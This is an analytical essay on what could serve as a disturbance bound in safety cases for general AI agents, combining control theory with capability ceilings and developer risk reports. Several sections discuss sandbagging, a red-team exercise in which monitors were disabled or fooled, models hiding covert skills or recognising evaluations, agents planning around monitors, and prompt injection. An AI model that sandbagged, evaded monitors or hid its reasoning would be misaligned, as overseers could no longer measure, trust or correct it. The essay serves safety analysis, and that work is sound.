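# What could serve as a disturbance bound in safety cases for general AI agents

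## What a disturbance bound does in a safety guarantee

A disturbance bound is a stated limit on the outside influences that a system has to withstand. Control engineers, who design the devices that hold an aircraft on course or a reactor at its working temperature, use such bounds to guarantee that a system will stay within safe conditions as long as disturbances such as gusts and sensor errors stay within the bound. The guarantee is only as reliable as the assumption that they will.

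General AI agents are language models connected to tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, which they use to pursue open-ended tasks over many steps. Developers and governments would like a guarantee that these agents will stay safe despite disturbances. They usually seek this through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. But nobody has stated how large a disturbance such an agent must withstand. Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) mostly offers evidence of safety under particular conditions, whereas control theory would offer proofs, and recommends using the theory's tools. The relevant branch, robust control, keeps a system stable despite *bounded* uncertainty, so its tools help only if something can serve as the bound.

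### The control model and a worked example

One line describes a controlled system:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

Here x is the state, which is everything about the system that matters at time t. The control u is what the controller chooses. The disturbance w is any influence that the controller does not choose and cannot fully predict. The rule f determines the next state from x, u and w. The uncertainty set W contains every disturbance for which the guarantee must hold.

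The designer also specifies which states are acceptable. From some of these, the controller can no longer prevent a failure. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a race car that is still on the track but going too fast to stay on it at the next bend. The controller therefore has to keep the system within a smaller set, called the safe set. For every state in the safe set, there must be a control that keeps the next state in the set, whichever w in W occurs. A system that starts in the safe set can then be kept there indefinitely, because each step starts where the last one ended.

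A simple example is a system whose state is a single number x, with x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), where u(t) is the controller's push and w(t) is the disturbance. The controller can push by at most 1 in either direction at each step, and the system is safe while x lies between −10 and 10. If disturbances never exceed 1 in size, the controller can keep x in this range forever, from any starting point in it and against any sequence of disturbances. At x = 10, the controller can push by −1, so even the worst disturbance, +1, leaves x at 10. Every other position in the range leaves at least as much room.

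Now suppose the state starts at x = 0 and an adversary chooses disturbances of up to 1.2. The controller's best first move is not to push, since a push in either direction would let the adversary drive the state further that way. The first disturbance takes the state to 1.2. From then on, the controller pushes back by 1 and the adversary pushes out by 1.2, so the state moves outward by 0.2 per step. After t steps the state is 1 + 0.2t, which is exactly 10 at step 45 and 10.2 at step 46.

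No other controller would have done better. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) derives a formula for the size of disturbance above which no guarantee is possible. For this system, the limit is 1 + 9/k. If disturbances can exceed it, no controller is guaranteed to last k steps, whatever the starting point. A disturbance of 1.2 first exceeds the limit at k = 46. The limit falls towards 1 as k grows, so an adversary with disturbances of 1.01 can also defeat any controller, but it takes 901 steps.

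Two features of this example carry over to harder cases. First, the guarantee ends abruptly. At 1.00 the system is safe forever, but at 1.01 it is certain to fail against a determined adversary. Widening the acceptable region only delays failure. With limits of −1,000 and 1,000, the adversary with 1.2 gets out at step 4,996. Second, the tolerable disturbance depends on how the state changes on its own. If the state shrank by a tenth at each step before control and disturbance acted on it, the limit would be 2. If it grew by a tenth, the limit would be about 0.91, however wide the acceptable region.

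### Kinds of bound

The worked example uses a bound on peak size, under which no single disturbance may exceed a stated value. Engineers use at least three other kinds of bound, and evidence for one kind often doesn't support another.

A bound on the total limits what disturbances add up to over time, usually measured as the sum of their squares, which engineers call energy. *Data-Driven Predictive Control with Adaptive Disturbance Attenuation for Constrained Systems* (2024) recommends it for temporary disturbances such as wind gusts, power outages and sensor failures, where past data or a weather report may help forecast the total. In the worked example, a controller starting from 0 can withstand every sequence of disturbances whose squares sum to 36 or less. A bound on the total neither implies a peak bound nor follows from one. This one permits a single disturbance of 6, which a peak bound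 of 1 forbids, and rules out a disturbance of 1.2 at every step for more than 25 steps.

A bound on the rate of change limits how much the disturbance can change from one step to the next. It helps when disturbances are large but change slowly, because the controller can then estimate the current disturbance and cancel it. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) points out that ignoring this slowness makes designs needlessly cautious. Suppose disturbances in the example stay below 0.9 and change by at most 0.1 per step. A controller that calculates the last disturbance from the last change in the state and counteracts it will soon bring x within 0.1 of zero and can keep it there. Without the rate bound, the controller can only be guaranteed to keep x within 0.9 of zero.

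The last kind describes disturbances by a probability distribution, so the guarantee is also probabilistic. Suppose the disturbances in the example again range up to 1.2, but are drawn uniformly from −1.2 to 1.2, independently at each step. If the controller always pushes towards zero, there is a less than one in 10^70 chance at any given step that a run of disturbances begins which carries the state out. An adversary choosing disturbances from the same range could push the state out in 46 steps, so the safety of the random case depends entirely on the disturbances being independent.

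Engineers who are unsure of the disturbance distribution can ask for a guarantee that holds over a whole family of distributions. *Distributionally robust LMI synthesis for LTI systems* (2025) does this for a wind turbine. The resulting controller meets its requirements under the worst wind distribution in the family, but it works its actuators harder to do so. That worst case has a wind variance of about 1.94 m²/s² along the turbine's axis, which the paper checks against standard turbulence models. The designers could make this check because meteorologists had studied wind independently, for other purposes.

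### What published guarantees assume

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems (computer-controlled machines such as cars, drones and robots) and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They distinguish a guarantee proved about a model from one that holds for the real machine. If the model has a property, and the assumption linking the model to the machine holds in the machine's environment, then the machine has the property too. If the assumption fails, the proof is still correct about the model but no longer applies to the machine.

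Of the labels that Li and colleagues gave to assumptions, 53.8% concerned how the model simplifies the system and how faithful it is. Assumptions about the environment and other agents, the closest thing to a disturbance bound, made up 7.1%. Authors seldom stated what their guarantees required of sensors and the software that interprets sensor data, even where safety plainly depended on them. They also seldom stated what they required of neural networks, usually covering them with general assumptions about the model. Many safety guarantees held only from particular starting states. When authors dealt with uncertainty, they often used fixed worst-case limits, so a reader can't tell how likely those limits are to hold.

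Li and colleagues recommend that a paper state two separate probabilities. The first is how likely the guarantee is to hold in a given run of the system. The second, which people tend to leave out, is how confident one can be in the first, given that it is based on a finite sample of data.

This survey covers what researchers write, which may differ from what companies do when they certify a product. Page limits alone could explain some of the omissions. The sorting was done by hand, and "model" may have served as a catch-all category. The survey did not cover security, so it provides little evidence about adversaries. Still, these fields have used the method for decades, and if they often state their conditions only partly for a drone, a complete statement for an agent with a web browser would be surprising.

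### Safety cases and their four kinds of argument

Safety engineers can state conditions such as a disturbance bound in a safety case. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and it has since spread to aviation, railways, medicine and defense. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all this is valid. The paper's example of an objective is to keep the probability of an event that kills a thousand people or more below one in ten million per year. A disturbance bound belongs to the scope if the case simply assumes it, but for AI agents the case will nearly always have to establish the bound,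 which makes it part of the arguments.

Most work on safety cases for advanced AI builds on *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines the goal as keeping the probability of catastrophe over a deployment period below a threshold, such as 0.1%, and sorts the available arguments into four categories.

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without supervision. A red team, whose members play the attacker, lists strategies for causing harm and turns them into test tasks. The model fails the tasks even after training meant to make it succeed.
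- Control measures: the system might cause a catastrophe if left alone, but monitoring, isolation and similar restrictions prevent it. The argument assumes that some users and some copies of the model pursue their best available strategy, and tries to show that the restrictions defeat it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe, even with the restrictions in place, and will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. The evidence is its behavior across a wide range of tests, plus some reason to expect the same behavior in use.
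- Deference: AI advisors judge that the system is safe, and their judgment is at least as reliable as that of human decision-makers.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models grow more capable. In the control model's terms, an inability argument limits the disturbance at its source, and control measures limit how much of it reaches the state. A trustworthiness argument concerns which of the possible disturbances will occur, so it resembles a claim about a distribution and has the same weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues single out distribution shift (a difference between the situations met in testing and those met in use) and rare inputs that testing never samples. A deference argument relies on a bound that someone else provides.

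Some safety engineers are unhappy with how AI researchers have adopted safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that these cases tend to begin when the model is finished, and conclude that it is safe because nobody found anything wrong with it. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test planes stayed in the air. The objection is fairly strong for disturbance bounds. In the worked example, the limit of 1 followed from the strength of the controller, which a designer chooses with the expected gusts in mind. There is much less reason to expect a limit to hold next month if somebody estimated it by watching what a finished agent does.

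### Why a general agent is harder

Winds can be compared by speed, but an agent's input may be any text, file or web page, and there is no natural measure by which one email is a larger disturbance than another. Buhl and colleagues note that leading AI systems will often be released widely, to many users who do whatever they like with them. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, add that designers cannot list in advance every way an agent built on a language model might fail. They conclude that testing alone can't provide the assurance needed for safety-critical uses. They also point out that one safeguard from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which corrects a system's actions to obey a formal specification, requires knowledge of how the environment responds to those actions, and that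 the environments of language-model agents don't meet this requirement. Their remedy includes an operating domain, the stated conditions of use for which a system's safety has been argued. Outside those conditions, every later guarantee lapses.

Some inputs come from people who want the agent to fail. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read as it works. An attacker who finds one input that works will send it again, so failures are no longer independent, as they were in the random case above, and the frequency of bad inputs last month is a poor guide to next month's. Clymer and colleagues describe a version of this problem as an example of distribution shift, since users collectively may put far more effort into breaking a model's safeguards than its evaluators did.

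One difficulty is that the agent may itself be a source of the disturbance. In an aircraft it is clear which part is the controller, but for an AI agent there are two ways to draw the control diagram. In the first, the agent is the controller and the disturbances are unexpected events in the world. In the second, the controller is the system around the agent, such as its monitors, its permissions and the staff who can switch it off. The agent's actions are then part of the disturbance w, because the surrounding system does not choose them and cannot fully predict them. A safety case that relies on control measures has to use the second diagram.

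This puts the opponent inside the control loop, and control theory has a matching worst case. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2026) treats safety as a game in which the disturbance is chosen after the controller's move is known. Trodden and colleagues describe an attack on unstable systems that cancels each control input as it arrives. An agent that could read its monitor's rules and plan its actions around them would have the same advantage. The agent need not be malicious to do this, but a bound that holds only for a well-meaning agent relies on much of what the safety case is meant to show.

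### The objection that no bound is known

Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, doubts that the method can be applied to AI at all. Engineers design bridges for a known range of loads, and cryptographers prove their systems secure against attackers with limited computing time. For AI, Shimi argues, the only known limits on optimization, meaning a system's ability to figure things out and change the world, are those set by physics, which are far too loose to design with. A researcher has three legitimate options: find a solution that needs no bound, find a real bound small enough to be useful, or enforce one. Shimi calls it "not an argument, just a wish" to assume a bound because it makes a proof work.

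The warning against wishing seems right. The claim about optimization is probably true too, but it proves less than it appears to. The guarantee in the worked example holds however intelligent the adversary is, as long as it can push by at most 1. So a safety case doesn't need a limit on how well an agent can optimize if it has a limit on what the agent's choices can do in the world, which is Shimi's third option.

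The reply works only if every influence of the agent passes through w, a limitation that Shimi's essay also identifies. Shimi warns that strong optimization would exploit whatever the model of the system leaves out, and compares this with attacks that read a computer's secrets from its power consumption, which the security proof never covered. If the agent can also affect the system through a channel missing from the model, a bound on w does not bound its total influence. Whether the model includes every channel is an empirical question about each system, and for some systems the answer may be good enough.

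### Five tests for a candidate bound

A safety case for a general AI agent needs a bound that plays the role of the gust speed. Candidates range from ceilings on a model's capability to limits on the harm of a single action. Five questions help to distinguish a usable bound from one that is only hoped for.

1. Does the safety case state the bound as a quantity? It should have a unit and a period, and it should be possible to imagine an observation that violates it. Li and colleagues left out of their count assumptions like "we assume the environment behaves reasonably", because nothing could ever breach them.

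2. Does the support for the bound stand independently of the conclusion? Turbulence measurements support a limit on wind whether or not the turbine is safe. "The agent has caused no harm so far, so the disturbances must be small enough" takes the conclusion and reads it backwards.

3. Does the bound hold against an agent or person who is trying to exceed it? The gap between 46 steps and one in 10^70 is the gap between passing and failing here. Average-case evidence, however plentiful, does not answer this question.

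4. Would anyone notice a breach in time? In the worked example, a disturbance of 1.2 shows up at once in the movement of the state, 45 steps before the exit. *Disturbance-adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* (2025) builds a controller on this idea, which enlarges its estimate of the disturbances whenever the state leaves its limits and shrinks it otherwise. That suits a building that may get too warm now and then. It is no use where the first violation is the catastrophe, and even early notice is worthless without something to do about it, such as a shutdown that still works.

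5. Is the bound tight enough to be useful? A bound can be true and vacuous, too loose to rule anything out. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) describes the bind that designers are in: the real disturbance may exceed the limit they assumed, while a generous limit makes the design overcautious or leaves no workable controller at all. If the designer in the worked example assumes disturbances of up to 3, to be on the safe side, no guarantee is possible, even if the real ones never pass 0.5. For an AI agent the counterpart is a case that holds only if the agent does nothing useful.

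## Ceilings on what the model can do

AI developers have relied most on the bound behind inability arguments, a ceiling on what the model can do even without safeguards. If the model really lacks an ability, its goals and its users' intentions do not matter, so the bound holds even against people trying to break it.

Evaluators can observe a model's attempts but not its ceiling, so they have to infer from failed attempts that no attempt would succeed.

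### An inability argument for cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked through such an argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test. They also list ways the claims could fail. The table follows their main example.

| Step | In the cyber example | What has to be true |
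|---|---|---|
| Harm scenario | With the model's help, a technical non-expert attacks critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice | The list of scenarios includes the easiest ways to do serious harm |
| Needed capability | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities at the apprentice's level | The scenario cannot succeed without this capability |
| Proxy task | Capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver searches a test system for a hidden string | A model that fails the exercises would also fail against real infrastructure |
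| Elicitation | Better prompts, added tools, and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) | The evaluators got as much out of the model as an attacker could |
| Score below threshold | The model scores below the apprentice's baseline | The evaluators measured the human baseline correctly |
| Margin | The threshold sits below the level that would cause real concern | The gap exceeds the combined errors of the other steps |

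Only the comparison with the apprentice's score produces a measured limit, and that limit applies to performance on exercises. The other steps, which must convert it into a limit on attacks, depend heavily on assumptions. Goemans and colleagues explicitly assume, without evidence, that they have identified every relevant feature of the exercises and every important reason why a test might understate ability.

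Developers need to test only the easiest scenarios, on the reasoning that a model that can't turn a novice into an apprentice is unlikely to help with anything harder. This is reasonable as long as tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models, but a model might be poor at an apprentice's routine tasks and excellent at one thing that experts find difficult. Governments also keep some attack methods secret, so a developer's list of scenarios may omit them.

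The template contains no ceiling for attacks unlike any on record. Goemans and colleagues instead ask the developer to watch for such attacks after release, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline quickly if necessary. They concede that harm may occur before the developer can respond, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

Their claims are also all-or-nothing, and they suggest that later work attach probabilities to them. If a case rests on five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five hold is 77%. A false claim need not mean a catastrophe, but an argument with a 23% chance of containing one can't by itself establish that the probability of catastrophe is below 0.1%. Buhl and colleagues sketch a general version in which the developer names several capability "red lines" and shows that the system crosses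 none of them. They do not claim that such a case would be sound even for near-term systems.

### A test score is a lower limit

A model that solves 30 of 100 exercises can solve at least those 30. Better prompts, more time or different tools might let it solve 50. Every test result therefore puts a lower limit on ability, but an inability argument needs an upper limit.

Let s be the ability that the test brought out, and c the ability at which the harm scenario becomes possible. Let e be the elicitation gap, the factor by which the model's true ability exceeds s. The argument holds if

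s × e < c

The evaluators know s and have an estimate of c. The ratio c/s is the safety margin, and the argument holds as long as e is smaller than this ratio. So the disturbance bound in an inability argument is a bound on e, which evaluators can't get by repeating the same test.

Goemans and colleagues base the bound on how hard evaluators try to improve the model's performance. They say evaluators should vary the prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, fine-tune it on relevant data, and repeat until the remaining failures seem genuine and further work brings little improvement. Ideally, evaluators stop only when no known method would predictably improve performance much. This rule is sensible, but it limits e only relative to what the evaluators know.

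How much elicitation effort is enough depends on the attacker. Limited effort may be enough for a scenario about novices, but a government's hackers may have a private collection of vulnerabilities, and fine-tuning on it could raise the model's capabilities beyond what the evaluators saw. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the threshold conservatively to leave room for this. They do not say how conservatively, and it is hard to see how they could, since people usually learn the size of an elicitation gap when someone closes it. A developer that wants to release a model also benefits from tasks that the model does badly on and from evaluators who give up early. Goemans and colleagues want independent reviewers to read the transcripts partly for this reason.

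The inequality also needs a scale on which "twice the ability" means something. Most benchmark scores only rank models, so a gap of ten points may be large or trivial. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides a scale with a unit. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people typically take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. Observations could at least show that a model has exceeded a threshold stated in hours.

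The task length that a model completes half the time measures its usefulness, however, and is a poor ceiling on what it can do. An attacker who can tell success from failure may need to succeed only once. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts will produce at least one success 63% of the time. A safety case built on time horizons should therefore set its threshold at the task length that the model almost never completes, although estimating that length takes far more test runs.

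### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately fails a test, can make the elicitation gap very large. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues judged that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, and treated it as a minor issue in a safety case about human misuse. It is a major issue in a safety case for an agent that may itself be the source of harm.

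Evaluators' main defense against a model that holds back is to fine-tune it on correct solutions. The model would need a sudden, large jump in capability to keep its score down through that training, and the trend across earlier models would offer some evidence against such a jump. But fine-tuning can fail even if the model doesn't resist it. The demonstrations may teach a method that doesn't suit the model, when it has a better one that the evaluators never thought of. Or the training may not carry over to tasks that the demonstrations left out.

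Evaluators can also read what the model writes while it reasons. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also found many cases of cheating, which is some evidence that it could detect misconduct. METR's confidence also rested partly on checklist answers from OpenAI, the model's developer.

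The method works only if a model cannot deliberately underperform without writing down its intention. In an exercise by METR (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, monitors that could read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. If that is right, the monitors are safe mostly because the models need to think in writing, and only slightly because the sabotage is difficult.

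### Gains after release

The elicitation gap can also widen after the test, because people keep building better tools around a released model and fine-tuning it on better data. Goemans and colleagues point out that a skilled attacker could turn a model into an agent more capable than the attacker and the model working together through a chat window, so they want evaluators to test agents separately. They suggest that developers follow public leaderboards to see which enhancements work on similar models, although the people with the most dangerous enhancements have the least reason to publish them.

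How long the bound has to last depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it, so the margin only has to last until the next review, plus the time a withdrawal takes. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download and copy its files, so the margin would have to cover every improvement anyone ever makes to it. Goemans and colleagues ask for more foresight in such cases, but no fixed margin seems likely to be enough. A developer might argue that defenders will have adapted by the time an old model becomes dangerous, but that argument relies on the world's defenses rather than the model's inability.

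### How Anthropic's ceiling moved

Anthropic's series of risk reports shows what happens to a ceiling as models improve. Much of the series concerns a model misusing its access inside a powerful organization, for example by corrupting safety research or planting weaknesses in code.

In an October 2025 pilot report, Anthropic (2025) judged that the risk from its model Claude Opus 4 that summer was very low but not negligible, partly because the model was unreliable on complex tasks. Serious sabotage usually takes many steps over a long period, so a model that is unreliable on long tasks would probably be unreliable at sabotage too. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 still listed limited reliability on complex tasks first among the reasons the model could not undermine the company's tests of its alignment.

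By April this reason had weakened. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at a wide range of tasks that would take a specialist hours or days. It also says the model had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions under study, so limited access alone could not rule any of them out. The report's capability analysis covered narrower skills: reasoning without leaving a written trace, keeping secrets, acting carefully and decisively, and sandbagging. Anthropic did not believe the model was good enough at deception to invalidate the report's evidence, and rated the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models.

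Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes this ceiling the first claim in its argument about misalignment. The claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to secretly undermine the oversight used to judge and restrain them. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

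In ten months, the argument went from "the model cannot do the work" to "the model can do the work but cannot hide it". The later ceiling restricts the developer less, because it permits a very useful model, but it is a weaker kind of bound. A model that can't hide a plan is harmless only if somebody is looking and can act on what they see, whereas a model that can't carry out a complex plan is harmless in that respect even if nobody is watching. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the argument presumes Anthropic catches misalignment mainly by reading the model's reasoning, so it is unclear what happens where nobody reads it, or where a model can infer that nobody does. By the usual definition, this is no longer a pure inability argument, since it fails if the safeguards are absent.

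The August claim rests on tests of several skills. According to Mowshowitz, the models did badly at reasoning opaquely, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and acting selectively. A year earlier, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had tried to establish a similar ceiling in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They presented five tests of a model's ability to get around oversight and eleven of its ability to reason about itself and its surroundings. They argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, and they found no concerning levels of either ability in the models of that time. Both efforts test skills involved in covert sabotage, which evaluators can measure without waiting for an attempt.

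Mowshowitz's main complaint is that all this evidence comes from evaluations, and a model with strong covert capabilities might be able to recognize an evaluation and behave accordingly. Anthropic lists the same worry among its report's limitations, and adds that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that capabilities may change suddenly with scale. Mowshowitz still thinks the claim is probably true for now. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if this one did.

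The objection is serious, but the evidence is less circular than it looks. A model must already have covert skills to hide them from evaluators, and if abilities grow gradually, some earlier model should have tried to hide its skills and done it badly. Anthropic made a similar argument in April, when it judged it very unlikely that its earlier models, up to Opus 4.6, had concealed dangerous goals without some intermediate failures that gave a warning. But the argument depends on small steps between models, and Anthropic gave it less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump from Opus 4.6 was larger than those between previous releases. A ceiling on covert capabilities therefore needs a limit on how fast they grow.

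Outside reviewers have checked this part of the argument in varying depth. For the pilot report, METR (2025) saw an unredacted version, sample data from alignment tests, and internal evidence about the model's autonomy. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) could also draw on its own measurement of the model's time horizon. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal August report, so they could check the reasoning but had to take the measurements on trust. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

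### Growth between tests

The state in a control system moves between one measurement and the next, and so does the ability of AI models. A bound on the rate of change, of the kind that helps with slowly varying disturbances, would let a ceiling measured today remain useful for a while. Let g be the factor by which ability grows before the next test. The condition becomes

s × e × g < c

Suppose a test finds that a model can handle two-hour tasks, and the harm scenario requires eight-hour tasks, so the safety margin is fourfold. The next test is six months away, roughly the gap between Anthropic's risk reports of February and August 2026.

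If ability doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/7), or about 1.8, in six months. This leaves room for an elicitation gap of 2.2. If ability doubles every three months, it grows fourfold in six months, which uses up the whole margin. The argument then fails unless the evaluators elicited the model's full ability. To keep growth between tests to 1.8-fold, the developer would have to test about every eleven weeks.

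Both rates are realistic. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months. An essay on METR's 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons*, put the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace ability grows 3.2-fold in six months, so the fourfold margin covers an elicitation gap of only 1.3-fold. The essay forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

These figures describe the best available models, not a single model over time. A developer that tests each new model before anyone uses it needs a rate bound only for improvements to existing models. The bound matters more when a company runs new models internally before fully assessing them, or when one safety case is meant to cover a series of releases. In practice, developers also compare a new model with one they have already assessed. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasons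 that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This shortcut saves work and is often reasonable, but a model can match its predecessor overall and still exceed it in the one skill that the ceiling concerns.

A rate bound also has to limit the largest step, but the measured doubling times are averages. One release like Mythos Preview can use up a margin that would have remained if progress had followed the trend line.

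More recent measurements suggest that the rate of improvement is rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast the company's models were improving. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. An index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

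The margin needed varies widely across that range. If a seven-month doubling time is sped up by a factor of 1.3, growth over six months is 2.2-fold, and if it is sped up by a factor of 3, growth is 5.9-fold. This is only an illustration, because the benchmark index and the time horizon are different scales. To be safe at the upper end, a developer would need a margin of nearly sixfold before any allowance for weak elicitation.

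The METR team judged, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October. This is a problem for any rate bound because a more capable model may help to build its successor sooner, whereas a gust of wind doesn't make the next gust stronger. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much help the measured speedup implies. Her model treats capability as the product of training compute and software efficiency, so their growth rates add. If compute grows no faster than before, doubling the overall rate requires software to improve about 2.5 times as fast where it previously supplied two-thirds of the growth, or 3 times as fast where it supplied half.

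Software research depends on both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of the software speedup, so a speedup of two to three takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises the figure to around ten, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The number is very uncertain and depends on a deliberately simple model. But if anything like it is right, the growth rate measured over the past year is a poor upper limit for next year's rate.

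Expert forecasts would not have served as a bound either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also shows that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 with released models alone and rose to about 1.9 when recent internal models were added. Outsiders who calculate a margin from public models are therefore probably using too low a rate.

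The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (2025) calls for developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but doesn't specify its size. The margin has to allow for capability gains after the assessment (g in the inequality) and weak elicitation (e), among other things, and the code sets no number for either. Goemans and colleagues also leave the size of the margin open when they refer to "sufficiently conservative" thresholds. A developer can estimate the margin with a calculation like the one above, but the growth rate is uncertain by a factor of two or more, and the elicitation gap is even harder to estimate.

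### Saturated tests and an early warning

A test can no longer support a ceiling once a model passes almost all of it. The score still shows a minimum level of ability, but the threshold has to lie above the score, and the scale has no room left above it. The August commentary reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had reached this point, and that the company kept its "low" rating for the risk from automated research with noticeably less conviction. The Decoder reported that METR could barely measure Claude Mythos. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure even as they grew.

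When a model passes the tests, developers have no evidence left for the argument that it is unable to cause harm. They then turn to other kinds of evidence, which tend to be weaker. Passing does not prove that the model is dangerous, because the tests are usually easier than the real tasks.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of its own staff, that the risk of its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate because the survey's sample was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument addressed full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before then. METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own evaluations and the absence of any public report of such automation supported it,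 but it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

Different measures of the same ability can also disagree. The August report covered an unreleased system that Anthropic called Model 2. Mowshowitz notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on the benchmark index, about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5. The ceiling in a safety case would therefore rise considerably if it were based on the substitution test, but hardly at all if it were based on the index. The substitution test seems closer to the harm in question, but Mythos 5's lower score suggests that the test does not track general capability closely.

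Anthropic's policy also contains a threshold for research acceleration. According to Cotra, the company reaches it if it observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the speedup plausibly comes from AI automating that research. In August, Anthropic publicly stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

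In the terms used above, the safety margin was 2/1.97, or 1.5%, on a quantity that nobody could measure to within 30%. Unsurprisingly, outside reviewers disagreed with the company about whether its models were below the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the threshold for dramatic acceleration had been passed by the autumn, while Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Readers cannot settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

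Although the early warning threshold was crossed, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Such a threshold should sit well below the point of danger, so that crossing it leaves time to act, but this only works if the warning arrives early. METR's review appeared sixteen weeks after the date it assessed, and if ability grows tenfold a year, it doubles in that time.

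Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold for automated research between its February and August reports. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording is acceptable, but he expects that if any leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way around it. There are good reasons to correct a badly defined threshold, and rules that nobody could relax would have to be loose from the start. But if a developer can raise a ceiling when a model reaches it, how well the ceiling limits the model's ability depends on how firmly the developer keeps to it.

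## Sandboxes and limits on permissions

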